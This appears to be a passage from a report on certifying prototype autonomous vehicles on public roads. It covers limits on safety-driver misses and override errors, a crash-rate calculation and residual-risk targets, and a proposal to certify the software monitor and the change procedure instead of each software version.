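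| Driver: misses at most 10% of the errors that get past the monitor | Staged errors of that kind, and records of attention during real shifts | Missed staged errors, or signs of inattention | New kinds of error, new working rules, or a fixed date for retesting |
| Authority: overrides defeat at most 1 in 1,000 of the monitor's corrections | Physical separation of software and brakes, fault tests, and a log of the monitor's status | The software drives while the monitor is off, or an override cancels a correction | Any change to controls, wiring or priority rules |
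| Residual risk: the total is at most 4 crashes per million miles, and no group of road users is worse off | The software's error rate, the claims above, tests of false interventions, and crash records | More crashes or near misses than predicted, especially with pedestrians | Every new software version |
| Change control: nobody drives with a change until someone has checked every claim it affects | Records of changes, checks and approvals | An unrecorded change | A change in the process or in who runs it |

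If the software makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million miles and every rate is at its limit, the total is about 3.6 crashes:

1,000 × 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) + 2.5 ≈ 3.6

The limits for the driver and for overrides are stricter here than in the earlier calculations, which allowed the driver to miss 15 per cent or overrides to defeat 1 correction in 200. Either of those limits alone used up the whole safety margin. With both, the total would be about 4.7, and the car would be more dangerous than a human driver. A reviewer should therefore check the sum as well as the separate claims.

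The same is true of confidence. If each of the seven claims has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 35 per cent. Some errors would matter little, but to reach the usual 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, the claims about the monitor, the driver and the overrides must each be established with more than 95 per cent confidence.

The claim about the driver is probably the hardest to certify. An assessor can inspect wiring and replay errors through a monitor, but there is no accepted test for whether a person will notice a rare mistake after three uneventful hours. Someone other than the employer should also sign for this claim. An outside assessor could choose which errors to stage, watch the tests and inspect a random sample of recordings from ordinary shifts.

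### Certifying a car that keeps changing

Loba and colleagues list as an open question how modifying a prototype affects its existing approval. Zenzic's general procedure is to identify the change, assess its effect on safety, get it approved and update the safety case. For a new version of experimental software, the developer could assess the effect by repeating the tests of the monitor and drivers on the new version's errors and checking for overrides and extra false interventions. The developer would then recalculate the total and compare it with the benchmark, for pedestrians and cyclists as well as for everyone together.

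An authority could then certify the protections and the procedure instead of each version. The certificate would name the monitor and its settings, the driver programme, the order of authority and the operating conditions. It would also set maximum error and miss rates for any version. The developer could install a new version within these limits without a new permit, but would have to apply again to change the monitor or test on faster roads.

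This goes further than the proposal by Stahl and colleagues, in which a fixed, approved monitor is enough. Since the monitor's miss rate depends on the software, the authority has to see the monitor's results for each software version, even if the monitor never changes. The authority also needs the power to stop the tests when an indicator passes its limit. California can already restrict or revoke a permit, but it would have to put a number on its standard of "unreasonable risk" for developers to know the limit in advance.
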